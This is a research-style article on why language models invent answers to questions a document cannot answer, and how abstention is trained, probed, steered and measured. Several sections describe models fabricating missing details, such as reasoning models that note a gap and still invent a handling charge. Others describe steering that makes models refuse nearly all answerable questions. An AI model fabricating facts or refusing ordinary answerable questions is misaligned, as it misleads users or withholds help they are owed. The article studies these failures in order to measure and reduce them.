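| Shi and colleagues, standard → 10% unanswerable | Mathematics | 90% → 85% | 92% → 15% | At most 15% after |
| Liang and colleagues, before → no unanswerable questions | Mixed | 49% → 68% | 91% → 96% | 19% → 1% |
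| Liang and colleagues, before → Abstain-R1 | Mixed | 49% → 57% | 91% → 32% | 19% → 20% |
| Deiseroth and colleagues, before → standard | Documents | 44% → 84% | 61% → 76% | 6% → 1% |
| Deiseroth and colleagues, before → Merlin-Arthur | Documents | 44% → 86% | 61% → 8% | 6% → 7% |

### Does separate training mean separate abilities?

These experiments show that developers can't assume a model that answers better will also abstain better. The two behaviours are separable in that practical sense, and Roig was right to suspect that training matters. But separable behaviours don't require separate mechanisms. Suppose a clerk copies details from leases onto a form and fills any empty box with a typical figure. If his manager tells him to write "not stated" instead, he may stop fabricating overnight by changing that habit, with no change in how well he reads.

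Some of the results look like a change of habit rather than a new ability. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, two of the models learned most of their refusals within the first 50 training steps. Merlin-Arthur training took 200 steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Five examples in a prompt produced most of Abstain-R1's improvement on its main test. Five examples probably wouldn't have been enough to teach the models to recognise unanswerable questions if they couldn't already.

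The HotpotQA results are harder to explain this way. All the models in that comparison, including the untrained ones, had instructions to reply "Reject" if the text didn't contain the answer. The untrained models still gave wrong answers to 49% to 65% of the questions when the evidence was hidden. Merlin-Arthur training must have added something that the instruction didn't. It may have taught the models to detect that evidence was missing, or to act on something they already detected. Their replies would look the same in either case.

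## Do the two abilities rely on different mechanisms inside the model?

A model that makes up a missing fact may have failed to detect that the fact was missing, or detected it and answered anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the model's replies, but they sometimes can from its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

A model computes its activations in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier in the text. A head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. When a model is about to write Hale's rent, for example, a head may put nearly all its weight on "$1,450" in the lease. Researchers can switch a head off and see how the reply changes. They can also train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations,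 such as whether the text contains the answer. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, although the model may not use it.

### Heads that copy facts from the text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used Kamradt's needle test to search for the attention heads that find facts. One needle was the claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. As the model wrote each token of its answer, they checked which heads gave their highest weight to that same token in the needle. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies in this way, so a head that copies nine of a needle's ten tokens scores 0.9.

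The researchers averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, their cut-off for a "retrieval head". They found such heads in every model they examined, across four model families.

Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while switching off 50 random heads did much less harm. With some retrieval heads off, a model might mention the sandwich from the needle but leave out the park, and with all of them off, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

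The same happened with questions about recent news articles, which the model couldn't have answered from training. Switching off retrieval heads reduced the overlap between its answers and the correct ones by up to 23.1%, while switching off random heads had no significant effect. Switching off retrieval heads had little effect on tests where the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

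#### Using the damage to train a model

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, repeated the experiment with paragraph-length answers. They used a program to check what share of the statements in each answer the documents supported:

| Retrieval heads switched off | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
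|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 82.1% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 48.2% | 53.6% | 70.8% |
| 100 | 35.6% | 41.1% | 51.5% |

The models also made similar kinds of mistakes with the heads off and on. Fabrications made up 36% of the errors with the heads off and 40% with them on, and incomplete answers made up about half in both cases.

The researchers turned this resemblance into a training method called RHIO. They switched off 100 heads in a model and had it write unfaithful answers. They then trained an intact model on both faithful and unfaithful answers, each labelled at the start with a marker for its kind. When the trained model writes an answer, it scores each possible next token under both markers. It multiplies the faithful score by 1.2 and subtracts 0.2 times the unfaithful score, which favours tokens that are more typical of faithful answers.

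On average, the documents supported 82.4% of Llama 2 7B's statements with RHIO and 73.0% after ordinary training on good answers. The figure for GPT-4o was 82.3%. Some of RHIO's gain may have come from leaving things out, because overall answer quality fell on three of the five question sets and rose on the other two.

#### How much this links the two abilities

These experiments show that a model that can't find a fact may invent one, so finding and fabricating are linked to that extent. But all the questions had answers in the text. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose documents with enough information, so their test doesn't measure how often a model abstains when the information is missing.

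The needle experiment also supports a different conclusion, that failing to find an answer doesn't automatically make a model abstain. If it did, the damaged models should have replied that the text doesn't mention San Francisco. Wu and colleagues list incomplete answers, invented answers and answers copied from the wrong part of the text, but no abstentions. The models still answered when their search failed, although they may rarely have abstained under any conditions, because they were early models and some had no training to follow instructions.

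Damage to retrieval heads also poorly explains why Llama 3.1 70B fabricated far more often than GLM 4.5 Air in Roig's study, since the two models found about as many facts.

Wu and colleagues found that further training leaves a model's retrieval heads largely unchanged. The heads' scores in a base model and in versions developed from it had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between different families. The experiments with unanswerable questions showed that training can greatly change how often a model abstains. If that training also leaves the retrieval heads largely unchanged, it must mostly be changing something else. However, Wu and colleagues didn't examine models trained to abstain.

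### A signal that the answer is missing

A model may internally represent a question as unanswerable even when it gives an answer. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three models of 11 to 30 billion weights and three reading tests.

For each model and test, the researchers took 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, each with a passage, and recorded the last layer's activations as the model produced the first token of its reply. They then trained a probe to separate the two kinds of question using a weighted sum of the activations, and tested it on new questions.

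The next table shows the results for Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion weights. The scores are F1 for identifying unanswerable questions, which combines the share of unanswerable questions identified with the share of "unanswerable" verdicts that were right. The last column is the score for calling every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

| Reading test | Model's replies, plain prompt | Model's replies, told it may abstain | Probe, plain prompt | Always "unanswerable" |
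|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 67 |
| Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 | 57 |

With the plain prompt, the model answered most of the unanswerable questions, but the probe could already distinguish many of them from answerable ones using the model's activations. Telling the model that it could abstain greatly changed its replies but barely changed the probe's scores. On Natural Questions, the probe scored 87.3 without this hint and 87.9 with it. The hint seems to have changed how the model used information it already had.

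The probe's score of 87 on Natural Questions is only a modest improvement on the 82 it would get by labelling every question unanswerable (last column), because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable. The results for SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are more convincing.

A probe could also learn to recognise how unanswerable questions are worded, without using any information about the passage. Slobodkin and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained on the model's first layer, which scored below 50. But the first layer represents only the token itself, not the question or the passage, so this comparison can't rule out clues in the wording. A probe trained on the question alone would be a better check.

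#### Does the same signal appear on other tests?

Slobodkin and colleagues found that their probes did worse on tests they weren't trained on, but still much better than the first-layer probes. This suggests that their probes had learned more than the quirks of one test.

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found much less consistent results with Gemma 2, another Google model. Their probes were right on 85% to 90% of SQuAD questions, but their results varied widely on other kinds of question. The probes did well at telling whether a set of equations contained the numbers needed to solve another equation, but badly on questions about the age of a named person, which were answerable only if the person was famous. Recognising that a passage lacks information may therefore produce a different signal from recognising a gap in what the model learned in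 training.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a signal that transferred better. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones. The difference is a *direction*, a list of numbers that describes how the activations change when the answer is missing. A new question's score is

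s = h · v,

where h is the list of activations for that question and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the products. A question with a score above a chosen threshold counts as unanswerable.

The researchers ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four reading tests. On the test it was trained on, an ordinary probe identified about 87% of the unanswerable questions, compared with about 83% for the direction. On other tests, the probe's average fell by 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%. But the best threshold varied between tests, and resetting it for each one removed most of the remaining loss.

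Lavi and colleagues reviewed 100 of the apparent errors by hand and found that 26 were due to wrong labels on the questions rather than to the method. But the direction worked less well on questions with false premises, scoring about 60 even with a new threshold, so it doesn't capture every reason to abstain equally well.

### Does changing the signal change the replies?

A probe shows that information is present, but only an intervention can show that it affects the reply. One such intervention is *steering*, in which researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction in the model's activations while it processes a question, and observe how the replies change.

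Steering had a very large effect in Lavi and colleagues' experiment. These are averages over the models and tests, and all the prompts allowed the model to abstain:

| Steering | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Abstained, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly toward abstaining | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Strongly toward answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |

The direction clearly affects whether the models abstain. But at full strength, steering toward abstention also made them refuse nearly all the answerable questions, so it doesn't reduce fabrication while keeping correct answers.

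The formula shows why. If researchers add a times the direction to the activations, the new score is

(h + av) · v = h · v + a.

Steering of this kind raises every question's score by the same amount, so the distance between answerable and unanswerable questions stays the same. This is almost exactly a change in the answer threshold. At the strongest settings, steering also made the replies somewhat worse at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.2 when steered toward answering and only 0.2 when steered toward abstaining, while the direction itself distinguishes the questions with a d′ of about 2.

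#### Erasing the signal

Slobodkin and colleagues tried removing the signal instead. They changed Flan-UL2's activations at the first token of the reply just enough that no probe of this simple kind could tell answerable from unanswerable questions, then gave the model the SQuAD questions again.

Removing this signal cut correct abstention by nearly half, from about 33% to 18%, as estimated from the reported overall scores. Exactly correct answers to answerable questions fell much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%. If both abilities depended equally on the signal, removing it should have harmed the answers more.

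This is a one-way dissociation inside a model, on questions about a text. But a greater readiness to answer would produce a similar result. The model already answered most questions, so there were few false refusals to turn into correct answers. The remaining abstentions also show that the model had other information to use, either in a form that a simple probe can't detect or in later tokens.

### Reasoning models that notice the gap and answer anyway

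In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using mathematics problems rather than documents. Some problems lacked a necessary number or condition, and the researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

When the models failed, they sometimes made up the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and used it to calculate an answer. At other times they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after writing that information might be missing.

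The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would have run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one of these points. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but this is weaker evidence because the request reveals that the problem has no answer.

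A probe trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems became more accurate as the models' reasoning went on. By the end, it classified over 80% of the problems correctly for most of the models. But if a model writes "the problem lacks sufficient information" halfway through its reasoning, the probe may be detecting the effect of those words rather than information the model never expressed.

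Liu and colleagues then used the probe to monitor each model as it reasoned and encouraged it to abstain only when the probe indicated a gap. Unlike constant steering, this treats the two kinds of question differently.

| Model | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
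| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

Correct abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, while accuracy changed by less than 3 points. As in Shi and colleagues' experiment, false refusals on hard problems may not lower accuracy, so an easier set is more informative. On that set, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct abstention rose from 47.7% to 77.3% while its accuracy stayed at about 90%, so it refused at most about 10% of the answerable problems.

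The title's "err knowingly" overstates the evidence. The models had usable information about the gap and often didn't use it, but that doesn't establish that they knew the answer was wrong when they gave it.

A similar pattern appears with video. In *EvOrderBench* (2026), models receive a few frames from a video and have to say which of two actions happened first. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking was instructed in the prompt not to put an unseen action in order. It wrote that no frame showed one of the actions, but still answered that the other came first.

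### Is there a separate refusal step?

If a model can detect that information is missing and still answer, something other than detection must determine whether it abstains. Several studies have looked for this mechanism by comparing different reasons to refuse.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals on safety grounds. A model might decline to give a phone number because the person is fictional, or because the person is real and the number is private. They wrote 213 sets of closely matched requests, each containing requests meant to prompt both kinds of refusal and an answerable version of each. They calculated a direction for each kind of refusal in six models.

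The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity that reached 0.70 to 0.79 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Signals specific to one kind of refusal appeared mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a shared mechanism first triggers refusal, and later layers add the specific reason.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less overlap than Son and colleagues did. They compared ambiguous questions, questions about fictional people or things, and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. The most effective directions for these categories had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19. Two random directions with the same number of dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the directions overlap somewhat but are mostly different. Son and colleagues used the same topics and wording for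 both kinds of refusal, while Itai and colleagues took each kind from a different collection of questions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Even a small overlap can affect fabrication. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who played the fictional character Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*. The model initially wrote that it didn't recall such a character. The researchers then subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, a change not meant to affect the model's knowledge of films, and the model answered that Emily Lacey, an invented actress, had played her.

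#### A default refusal

Itai and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who found a mechanism that makes a language model refuse by default. When a question names a person or thing the model has information about, certain *features* (patterns of activations that correspond to something recognisable) become active and suppress the refusal, so the model answers. If these features become active by mistake, the model may answer without having the necessary facts. The Anthropic researchers could cause both refusals and hallucinations by changing the activations.

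This mechanism concerns knowledge stored in the model's weights. Models may use a similar one for documents, which is only an inference but would explain some mistakes. A question about the pet deposit in Hale's lease partly matches the document, because the lease exists and includes a security deposit. If that partial match suppressed the default refusal, the model would answer even though the lease mentions no pet deposit. A question about Mr Petrov, who appears nowhere in the document, would produce a weaker match, which would be less likely to suppress the refusal.

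The video results fit this idea. When the frames showed one of the two actions instead of neither, correct abstention fell by 19 to 75 percentage points in all but one of the open models that *EvOrderBench* tested. It fell by only 4 to 9 points in the closed models. The open models seem to have answered when the frames were relevant to the question, even if the frames didn't show enough to answer it. The added text in DeclineCraft may have had the same effect.

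### Shared search, separate refusal

These findings suggest that the model may work in two steps. It first searches the document, and the result affects its answers to both kinds of question. It then either uses what it found or abstains. Two models could search equally well but differ in the second step, which would explain how they can have similar grounding accuracy but very different fabrication rates.

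This reading is plausible, but the evidence comes from different models and tasks. The retrieval-head experiments include no unanswerable questions, and most of the work on refusal doesn't use documents. The second step could also fail either because the model receives a poor signal that nothing was found or because it receives a good signal and doesn't act on it.

A good way to separate these possibilities would be to train the same kind of probe on GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B, using Roig's leases. If the probes were equally accurate, Llama's fabrications would probably come from failing to act on the signal. If Llama's probe did much worse, the model would be worse at detecting the gap.

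A more decisive experiment would damage each step and measure the effect on the other. RIKER could supply two copies of each lease, identical except that only one has a pet clause. Researchers could then ask the same question about both copies, so its wording couldn't reveal whether the answer is missing. They would switch off the retrieval heads and check whether a probe can still distinguish the two copies. Separately, they would erase the signal for a missing answer and check whether the model still reports the pet deposit when the lease includes one.

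| Account | Probe after retrieval heads are off | Correct answers after the missing-answer signal is erased |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism throughout | Falls toward chance | Fall sharply |
| Shared search, separate refusal step | Falls toward chance | Hardly change |
| Separate mechanisms throughout | Hardly changes | Hardly change |

The outcome of the first test is hard to predict because retrieval heads are defined by copying, and a model that can't copy the pet deposit might still detect that the clause is there. The erasure experiment with Flan-UL2 is a partial version of the second test, and its result is evidence against a single mechanism.

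The researchers would also need to switch off random heads and erase random directions, to check that the effects didn't just come from general damage to the model. They should count false refusals and wrong answers separately, and repeat each intervention at several strengths, to rule out the possibility that it only changed the model's threshold for answering.

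## How should the two scores be reported and used to choose a model?

Someone choosing a model to answer questions about leases can use its two scores without knowing what mechanisms produce them. They do need to know how often people will ask about things the leases don't contain. If p is the share of unanswerable questions, a model's total error rate is

total error = (1 − p)(1 − grounding accuracy) + p × fabrication rate.

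In Roig's March results, GLM 4.5 Air had a grounding accuracy of 91.07% and a fabrication rate of 5.75%. Llama 4 Maverick had 96.73% and 28.67%. Maverick is better at finding facts and GLM is better at not inventing them, so the model with fewer errors depends on p:

| Share of unanswerable questions | Total error, GLM 4.5 Air | Total error, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 5.8% |
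| 20% | 8.3% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 7.3% | 16.0% |

Maverick leads by 5.66 points on answerable questions, and GLM leads by 22.92 points on unanswerable ones. If p is the share of questions that are unanswerable, the two models' overall error rates are equal when (1 − p) × 5.66 = p × 22.92, which gives p = 19.8%.

Any combined score assumes a value of p, the share of questions that are unanswerable. In March, Roig's faithfulness score was 92.66% for GLM and 84.03% for Maverick, which is what the formula gives at p = 50%. In January, only about one in six of the questions behind the same score was unanswerable. With January's mix, the March results would give GLM 91.6% and Maverick 92.5%, reversing their order without any change in either model. Readers who have the two separate scores can calculate a combined score using their own p.

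### How common are unanswerable questions?

There is little evidence of how often questions are unanswerable in real use. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* describes an assistant that fills in forms from a student's documents. In automated testing, it flagged about 15–20% of the form questions as unanswerable. For example, a form may include a question about criminal convictions when the student has uploaded no legal documents. If 15% of questions were unanswerable, GLM would make errors on 8.5% of all questions and Maverick on 7.1%. At 20%, they would be almost level. The share for leases could be quite different, since applicants all answer the same questions, while a tenant may ask about a pet clause because she remembers seeing one.

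The 15–20% is also a count of the assistant's own flags, which include false refusals and leave out every unanswerable question that it answered anyway. If F is a system's fabrication rate and R its rate of false refusals, then

share flagged = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)R.

If a system with F = 50% and R = 2% flags 17.5% of its questions as unanswerable, then about 32% of all the questions it receives are unanswerable. A low refusal rate in a company's records can therefore mean either that most questions have answers or that the system is inventing answers to many that don't.

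It is safer to take a random sample of real questions and have a person look for the answers. If 40 out of 200 are unanswerable, p is 20%, give or take about 5.5 points. That range is too wide to show which of these two models makes fewer errors, but their error rates differ by less than 2 points anywhere in it, so the choice would hardly matter if all errors were equally bad.

### When a fabricated answer costs more than a refusal

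False refusals and wrong answers usually aren't equally bad. If a model wrongly reports that the lease doesn't state the rent, the tenant can look for herself, but if it invents a figure, she may pay the wrong amount. Suppose a false refusal has a penalty of 1 and any wrong figure, whether misread or invented, has a penalty of C. The crossing point then depends on what fraction of each model's errors on answerable questions were refusals, which Roig doesn't report. The table assumes this fraction is the same for both models and gives the share of unanswerable questions above which GLM has the lower average penalty.

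| Cost of a wrong figure (C) | All errors on answerable questions are refusals | Half are refusals | None are refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 13% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 12% | 20% |

The two models may differ in how their errors divide between refusals and wrong figures. If GLM's errors were all refusals and Maverick's were all wrong figures, GLM would be the better choice at every p once C passed 2.7. If the reverse were true and C were 4, Maverick would be the better choice until p reached 26%. Anyone who cares more about wrong answers than about refusals therefore needs separate counts of the two on answerable questions, as well as the fabrication rate.

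### Tests that penalise wrong answers

Some evaluators subtract points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products this way, taking away k points for each wrong answer. Its main setting was k = 4, at which answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%.

They collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and gave all three products the same collection. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these as the unanswerable questions and scored any answer to them as −k, even a true one. Each product answered every question three times.

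| Product | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy when it answered | Unanswerable questions answered | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| Google Gemini | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.645 |

Gemini had the highest accuracy because it answered almost everything, but it ranked last of the three when the penalty, k, was 9. The 18 unanswerable questions alone caused that drop. Without them, Gemini would still have beaten CustomGPT.ai at k = 9, by about 0.76 to 0.68.

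Gemini's 98.1%, however, overstates how often it fabricated. Of its 53 answers to unanswerable questions, 33 were true, presumably because the model remembered the facts from training. Only 20 of its 54 replies, or 37%, were wrong. The scoring by do Rosario and colleagues penalises the true answers too, because a model has no such memories of a private contract and might invent something instead. That worry is reasonable, but they didn't test private documents.

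All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but the set-up doesn't seem to have favoured their product. It did not get the best score, and it was the only one of the three products that ran without an instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer.

Penalizing wrong answers can also change how the newest models rank. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge whose main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score is 46, which implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and its published figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and only 5% wrong. The test supplies no documents,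 so these results are a poor guide to how well either model would answer questions about a document such as a lease.

A penalty doesn't remove the problem with combined scores. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained from every question would score 0, enough to rank fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

#### Should the model know the penalty?

To measure how the products behave as sold, do Rosario and colleagues didn't tell them about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the penalty in the prompt. They argue that if the confidence threshold is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one make different trade-offs, and no model is best in general unless it is always right. If the threshold is stated, one model could be best at every setting. An evaluator could ask the same questions with several stated thresholds and check whether the model makes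 fewer errors as the threshold rises.

The right way to test a model before choosing it depends on who will write the prompts. A company that controls the standing instructions can state a threshold there, and should test the model with that threshold. If staff will type questions into a finished product, a test with a stated threshold would measure behaviour they will rarely see.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four well-known benchmarks and finds that none gives any credit for abstaining. A model's rank on a general leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of its fabrication rate.

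### How many questions does a test need?

If a model's true fabrication rate is f, the chance that it fabricates nothing on n separate questions is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Unanswerable questions, none fabricated | Highest compatible fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
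| 11 | 24% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For all but the smallest tests, 3/n is a good approximation. A model that fabricates nothing in a small test may still fabricate in a larger one. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 fabricated nothing in Roig's main January test, which had about eleven unanswerable questions at that length, but it fabricated 2.1% of the time in the expanded test, which had 600.

*Beyond Top-K* (2026) compares several ways of searching a document but includes only five unanswerable questions. Two of the systems fabricated no answers to those five, but their true fabrication rate could still be as high as 45%. One of the two also abstained on eight answerable questions, so its perfect result may reflect caution more than skill.

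The closer two models are, the more questions an evaluator needs to tell them apart. About 40 unanswerable questions per model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between GLM 4.5 Air and Maverick at the 5% significance level. Distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 per model.

Running the same questions again adds much less information than writing new ones, because a model that invents a pet deposit once will probably invent one the next time. If ρ is the correlation between repeated replies to the same question, then n questions with m runs each are worth about

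nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate questions. With ρ = 0.8, for example, eight runs of eleven questions produce 88 replies but are worth only about 13 questions.

In the RAG comparison, CustomGPT.ai answered 9 of 54 unanswerable trials, and Do Rosario and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 29%. But those trials were three runs of the same 18 questions, and the number answered changed by at most one between runs. Counting the result as 3 out of 18 questions widens the interval to about 6% to 39%. The researchers also count questions rather than trials when they compare their product with OpenAI's, and conclude that 3 out of 18 can't be distinguished from 4 out of 18.

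The choice of questions can affect the score even in a larger test. Roig asked Qwen3 235B four sets of 150 unanswerable questions about the same documents, running each set eight times. The model's fabrication rate was 11.2% on one set and 18.5% on another. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that large between sets of 150 questions.

### A minimal test

An evaluator can start with about 300 questions that people really ask and documents that answer them. For each question, she makes a copy of the document with the answer deleted. She then asks the model the same question about each version in separate conversations, so that the wording doesn't reveal whether the document contains the answer.

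The evaluator has to delete every passage that states the answer or lets a reader work it out. If a lease states the rent as $1,450 and also sets a late fee of "10% of the monthly rent, or $145", removing only the first figure leaves the rent easy to calculate. The evaluator should also renumber the clauses so that no gap shows, and have someone else try to answer the question from the edited copy.

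Looking at the two replies together is more informative than looking at two averages:

| Reply with the answer present | Reply with the answer deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Abstains | The model handles both cases |
| Correct | The same answer | It remembered the fact, or the deletion missed a copy |
| Correct | A different, specific answer | It can find the fact but fabricates when the fact is missing |
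| Refuses | Abstains | It is too cautious, or its search failed |
| Wrong | A specific answer | It reads badly, answers too readily, or both |

The third row shows the pattern Roig describes, and matched pairs can show it for individual questions. Setiawan uses similar logic to measure caution. He counts a false abstention only if the model has already answered that question correctly with full evidence. This avoids penalising a model for declining a question it would have got wrong. But every question should count when choosing a model, because every error affects the user.

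*Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (2026) uses a similar design for a whole collection of documents. It tests a system that finds troubleshooting procedures for operators of large, computer-controlled equipment, using three versions of a knowledge base, each with less information than the last. A middle version like this one could show whether a model fabricates more when the documents contain something close to the answer than when they contain nothing relevant.

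Deletion produces only one kind of unanswerable question, which asks for a missing detail. The test also needs questions about people who don't appear in the documents, questions with false premises, and questions that combine several facts, one of which is missing. Writing the last kind by hand is slow, but *Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (2025) presents an automated method and 3,048 questions generated with it from two large document collections. The evaluator should report results for each kind separately, which requires more questions. If 300 questions are divided equally among the four kinds, a model that never fabricates on one kind in the test could still have a true fabrication rate of up to about 4% on that kind.

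#### Matching the conditions of use

Evaluators should test models with the prompt that people will use. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports how often models chose "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions when that was the right answer. GPT-4o did so 3.7% of the time with a basic prompt and 44.4–51.8% of the time with prompts that warned it that some questions might be unanswerable. Without a warning, the newer GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the answerable questions correctly but chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of the questions that called for it. These questions came without documents, so the effect may be larger or smaller for leases. Still, an evaluator who adds a warning that users' prompts won't include could measure a much lower fabrication rate than users will get.

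Roig recommends testing models at the length of the documents they will actually be used on, and his January results show that length can change which model is better. At 32,000 tokens, Maverick's grounding accuracy was 86.6% and GLM 4.5 Air's was 83.9%, so Maverick would make fewer errors if fewer than about 11% of the questions were unanswerable. At 128,000 tokens, GLM had slightly higher grounding accuracy, 84.4% to Maverick's 83.4%, and fabricated answers to 17.9% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 47.1% for Maverick. GLM would therefore be the better choice at that length, whatever the share of unanswerable questions.
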